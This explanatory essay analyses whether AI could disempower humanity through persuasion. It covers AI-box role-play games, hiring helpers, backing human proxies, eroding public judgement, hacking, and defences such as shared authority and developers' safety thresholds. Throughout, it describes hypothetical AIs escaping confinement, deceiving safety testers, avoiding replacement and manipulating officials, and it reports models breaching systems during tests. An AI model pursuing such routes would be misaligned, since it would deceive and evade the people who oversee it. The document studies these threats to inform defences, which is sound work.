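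Some takeover arguments barely depend on persuasion. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that someone will, that some of it will have goals its designers didn't intend, and that it will then try. None of these premises is about persuasion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have, along with others such as hacking and inventing new technology. He suggests an AI could use it to recruit supporters, talk its way out of confinement, or steer governments and companies.

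Five routes through people need very different amounts of influence:

| Route | Who has to be influenced | Influence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking a guard into releasing a confined AI | One of a few people, once | High if the guard is wary | Release is only a first step |
| Hiring helpers | Dozens or hundreds, for small tasks | Ordinary, if the AI has money | Someone may report it |
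| Gathering a following | Thousands, for years | That of a charismatic leader | Few followers control anything important |
| Winning over a few leaders | Particular people, repeatedly | That of a trusted adviser, or more | Other powerful people resist |
| Degrading society's shared judgement | Nobody in particular | Small effects on very many people | The AI may gain nothing |

None of them requires arbitrary control, so showing that nobody can be made to do just anything would not refute any of these arguments.

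### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky began using a role-playing game to test his claim that a superintelligence sealed in a computer would talk its way out. He played the AI, and a person who doubted his claim played the guard, or "gatekeeper". They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. If the guard hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

After two games, he wrote down fuller rules. The guard has to keep talking but can resist by any means, including bad logic and stepping out of character. The AI player can lie and make any argument, but can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the guard into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The guard must decide without consulting friends, and neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree.

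Other people have since played with similar rules. These are the best-known games:

| AI player | Guard | Stake | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Three others | Much larger; offers reached thousands of dollars | Once in three |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | Tuxedage | Not stated | No |
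| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | Not stated | Yes |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Yes |

In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage changed the rules to stop guards from typing "k" after every message or browsing the internet during the game. He also reported losing one game earlier in 2013 and two more that September.

The results show that some people give in to persuasion they were sure they could resist. Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, had thought losing was impossible, but lost after about four hours and was exhausted by the end. The releases in the table are a poor guide to how often guards give in, because guards who keep refusing have little to write about. At least two people who commented on Datawitch's account had won as guards, and Tuxedage thought the AI's wins were rare among the many games played.

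The guards also knew that the AI was a person in a chat window, and many gave up only $10 or $20 by losing. Yudkowsky won both of his early games. In his three later games, the guards had to pay him if they released the AI, and he won only one. The higher stakes may have made the guards more stubborn, but five games are too few to tell. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would have won both early games 30% of the time.

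Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that people couldn't read one winning argument and decide that they would have resisted it. But the secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether a guard gave in for some other reason, such as wanting people to take AI risk seriously. One reader checked the log of SoundLogic's game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. SoundLogic later stopped agreeing with the decision to release the AI, but a real guard who changed their mind might be too late to reverse it.

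The games are equally weak evidence that a guard could resist a superintelligence. Humans played the AI, had only a few hours, and couldn't use bribery, real threats or trickery, which in experiments have got people to do far more than arguments have. Datawitch points out that a real guard might have to talk to the AI for eight hours every working day. Even if the guards had won every game, we would learn little about how a guard would cope with that. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

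Prisons offer some real-life evidence. One of Datawitch's commenters observes that prisoners have every reason to talk their way past staff and almost never manage it, though another lists several escapes by other means. In 2015, two murderers at a New York prison won the affection of Joyce Mitchell, who supervised its tailor shop. She hid tools in frozen meat, which a guard delivered to the men without knowing what was inside. They got out, but Mitchell lost her nerve and didn't bring the getaway car. Police killed one and caught the other within about three weeks. The prisoners needed help from only a few people among hundreds, but their plan still depended on Mitchell, who backed out.

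Most AI systems are no longer confined in this way, because companies connect them to the internet. The modern equivalent of the guard is an employee who decides whether a new model is safe to release. One of Datawitch's commenters thinks such employees overestimate their resistance to persuasion. These employees would presumably see test results as well as the model's own words, so the model might have to deceive them about its abilities or aims.

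### Helpers and followers

An AI with enough money and ordinary persuasive skill can hire willing strangers and give each a harmless-looking errand, so it doesn't have to persuade a wary guard.

Paying for errands doesn't easily give an AI lasting power. It could pay 500 people to photograph a building's doors and still have no way to get inside. To control a data centre or a power station, it would need someone with access, and such people are fewer, better paid and more closely watched than people who run errands. Hiring is therefore most plausible as a way to complete one physical step in a plan that depends on something else, such as theft or hacking.

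Followers might do more for an AI than employees would. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable AI that isn't especially clever but has won the attachment of several talented people. It introduces them to one another, and because each trusts it, they cooperate better than strangers would. They might win a politician's trust for it, improve its abilities or discredit its opponents, perhaps on their own initiative. In this scenario the AI contributes by coordinating people, so it doesn't need brilliant arguments.

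Followers with the right skills would be hard to find. The same commenter has the impression that few young engineers and security experts, who would be most useful, are in love with chatbots. That is anecdotal, but even a large following might include few useful people. Suppose that 1,200 people would commit a crime to save a chatbot, as in the earlier calculation, and that one worker in 1,000 controls something that matters. On average, only about one of the 1,200 would control something that matters. A following without such people could still gain power by growing into a political movement, but it would have to win over people who don't love the AI.

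The essay suggests that an AI could influence children, as religions have done, if adults proved too hard to persuade. This could produce more committed followers, but it would take many years, giving parents and schools plenty of time to notice.

### The argument from dictators

Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took control of countries with only human abilities. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that a superintelligence could therefore do the same by choosing ambitious people and helping them. The AI would back several of them at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The essay describes this route mainly to show that takeover through people is possible, and says an AI would probably find faster ones.

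Hitler's career supports part of this argument but also shows why circumstances matter. His party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18.3% in September 1930, after the Depression had begun, and 37.3% in July 1932. He was the same speaker with much the same beliefs, so most of the increase must have come from the crisis and a better-organised party. He never won a majority in a free election. He became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservative politicians thought they could control him and persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him.

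The essay replies that an AI could wait for a crisis or help to cause one. Lenin had failed for years before the First World War gave him his chance. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the revolution, and by November he was running the Russian government. He exploited an opportunity he hadn't foreseen, and a more capable planner might need less luck.

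Waiting may be harder for an AI than it was for Lenin. Companies replace their models often, and GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT even though many users begged OpenAI to keep it. To wait ten years, an AI would have to avoid replacement, escape by copying itself elsewhere, or rely on later models to share its goals.

Backing many proxies would help in principle, as approaching many technicians does. But nobody knows whether each proxy's chance of taking over a country is 1% or one in a million. The essay points out that open ambition for power is much more common among dictators than among other people, which suggests that ambition helped them and that they didn't succeed by pure luck. But this comparison doesn't show how many equally ambitious people failed. The proxies' chances also wouldn't be independent if exposing one of them revealed that the same AI was advising the others.

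Another objection is that societies fight back against would-be rulers, but sometimes they do so too weakly. A German court convicted Hitler of treason after he tried to seize power in 1923, but he served only about nine months of a five-year sentence. The people in power knew what he wanted, so the fourth premise can hold even when people detect the danger. An AI might have an advantage over Hitler if its proxy looked like an ordinary politician who used AI, as most politicians soon may.

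Even a successful proxy would hold power for himself, so the AI would still have to keep him from ignoring it or switching it off, perhaps by becoming the adviser whose judgement he no longer checks. The proxy would also depend on soldiers, police and officials. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to coups by members of their own regimes. The essay predicts that AI surveillance will make such disloyalty easier to prevent. That is plausible, but the ruler would need to install it before his rivals acted.

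The essay also proposes a shorter route, in which an AI gets the agreement of the head of an AI company. Such a company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to close to a billion people, so an AI that controlled the company could spread spyware or look for followers among its users. OpenAI's history suggests that one person's agreement might not be enough. In November 2023, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning, then restored him five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. An AI would probably have to win over several groups in such a company, including the board and staff, or hide its purpose from them.

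### A society that can't agree on the facts

An AI could also benefit if people became worse at working out what is true. Governments might use AI to censor critics far more cheaply, parties might tailor propaganda to every voter, and companies might sell companions that agree with whatever their users think. Each change could be small, and none would require a power-seeking AI. But a divided public might dismiss real evidence of an AI's wrongdoing as propaganda, or fail to agree on a law in time.

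This route needs the least persuasion, since an average effect of a point or two on millions of people might be enough. It is also the least complete argument for takeover, because it explains how the defences in the fourth premise could weaken but not how an AI would then gain power. A badly informed society might become poorer and angrier without an AI taking over.

It is also difficult to test. People have blamed the printing press for religious wars and radio for fascism, though both also spread accurate information. Social media has raised similar fears, and its effect on polarisation remains disputed. A better test would track the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda over many years and compare them with the cost of exposing lies. If censorship and propaganda became cheaper at the same rate as exposing lies, the balance might hardly change.

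Commenters on *Slightly super persuasion will do* disagree about who would gain. One expects widely available AI to spread power more evenly by letting more people compete for influence. Another replies that the few companies able to afford the best machines could use them to concentrate power. Evidence that a campaign's reach can matter more than its skill favours the second view, because the owners of a popular chatbot already have an enormous audience.

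### Hacking, robots and defectors

An AI that can hack may not need persuasion. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic later found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Neither company's models had to persuade a person to give them access. Bostrom likewise says a confined AI might escape by hacking instead of manipulating its guards.

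If this is right, limits on persuasion offer less safety than they seem to. But hacking often works better with some help from people. In the British incident with the invented German engineer, an AI agent used fake people to press for approval of malicious code. Persuasion far too weak to take over a government might still be enough for the one step an AI can't complete through software.

An AI that depends on people to build its chips and repair its power lines is vulnerable because they can stop. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* asks what such an AI could do if it gained power. Another commenter answers that it would convince everyone that researchers had worked out how to make AI safe, speed up the building of robots that could run the economy, and take over once it no longer needed people.

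This is a strong reply because many people already want what the AI would ask for, and companies would build the robots for profit with little persuasion. The difficult part would be passing safety tests dishonestly, which depends more on the quality of the tests than on charm. The commenter adds that a safe AI would lead to the same events, except for the takeover. How fast companies install robots therefore couldn't show which kind of AI they had.

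Helpers who knowingly take part in an AI's plan pose a greater risk to it than unwitting ones. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of changing sides and exposing the plan, independently of the others. The chance that the plan stays secret for a year is then about 90% with ten helpers, but about one in 23,000 with 1,000 helpers. An AI could avoid this risk by keeping its helpers ignorant or by acting openly through a legal party or church, though an open movement gives its opponents time to organise.

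### Defences that don't depend on strong wills

The fourth premise fails if ordinary precautions catch an AI early enough. They can do this without making anyone immune to persuasion, as long as they ensure that one person's mistake isn't enough for the AI to succeed.

Shared authority does this most directly. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning over any one official:

| Who can approve the act | Chance that the AI gets approval |
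|---|---|
| One official | 5% |
| Any one of five officials | 23% |
| Two officials, both of whom must agree | 0.25% |
| At least three of five officials | 0.12% |

Adding people makes a system safer only if they have to agree. If each can act alone, the AI gets more chances to find someone it can persuade. The low figures also assume that the officials decide independently. If they all read the same AI-written briefing, one convincing lie could win over everyone, and the chance of success could return to about 5%. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of guards who could report their conversations to one another, but the standard game gives one guard sole authority, so its results reflect bad institutional design as much as human susceptibility to persuasion.

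Independent confirmation keeps a committee from being misled by a briefing that all its members share. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends having AI systems with conflicting goals check one another and report lies to people. It also advises governments not to give every copy of a model access to one large shared memory, which the copies could use to coordinate their stories. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicise any lies. According to the essay, none of its suggestions clearly solves the problem, partly because an AI that is trying to deceive people may already have survived training against deception.

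Another precaution is to limit how an AI can communicate. In the contest with debaters, the AI's lead disappeared when researchers made it write less and write more slowly. An organisation could apply similar limits to conversations about a dangerous decision, or require officials to wait a day before acting. Such rules would cause little disruption if they covered only rare decisions. They would be useless against an AI that had already earned an official's trust through years of good advice, and companies are unlikely to slow down every chatbot.

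Developers can also make models refuse to mislead people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), the current version of the study in which AI strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories, found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote such theories, while several other leading models complied. This is encouraging for cases where a person asks an AI to lie, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it had its own reasons for lying.

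### Developers' thresholds

AI companies set out in their safety policies which abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, autonomy, and biological, nuclear and similar threats, and rated each from low to critical. For persuasion, the high level meant outdoing the written work of world-class, nationally influential campaigners. The critical level meant being able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interests.

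OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced this with three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It also listed less developed concerns for further research, such as AI systems that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests. Persuasion is in neither group. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

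Some critics objected at the time. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version's clearer structure but says the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Keeping persuasion in the framework might therefore have protected people less than the critics hoped.

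OpenAI's decision is defensible. Persuasion is hard to measure, its effects in the world had been small, and a rule against campaigning may be more useful against political misuse than a laboratory score. But a usage policy restrains customers, whereas the takeover argument concerns a model acting for itself. The Model Spec does apply to models, and according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a revised version is built around five values that include honesty and supporting human agency. Yet it describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and a misaligned model is by definition one that doesn't behave as its makers want. Measuring how persuasive a model can be would provide a warning even if its makers were wrong about its goals.

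OpenAI was revising the framework again in 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the change followed signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, was close to the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned hacking and the monitoring of models, so the rewrite was no sign that persuasion would return to the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the model's hacking ability as critical. OpenAI's November summary of its safety work, *Managing frontier AI risk*, emphasises alignment, isolated test environments, blocking harmful requests, and monitoring. These could catch some manipulation, but they are general measures.

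Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. This threshold is much closer to what the five routes require than OpenAI's old critical level, which described nearly arbitrary control. An AI would not need to be able to convince almost anyone of anything to become a leader's most trusted adviser or recruit a hundred helpers.

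Any such threshold is only as good as the tests used to check it. Before releasing a model, a company can measure how well it persuades strangers in a 15-minute conversation, but not how much influence it will have over a minister who has used it every day for three years. To detect that influence, someone would have to keep checking after release, for instance by comparing the advice the model gives to different officials and following up when the officials all reach the same surprising conclusion.
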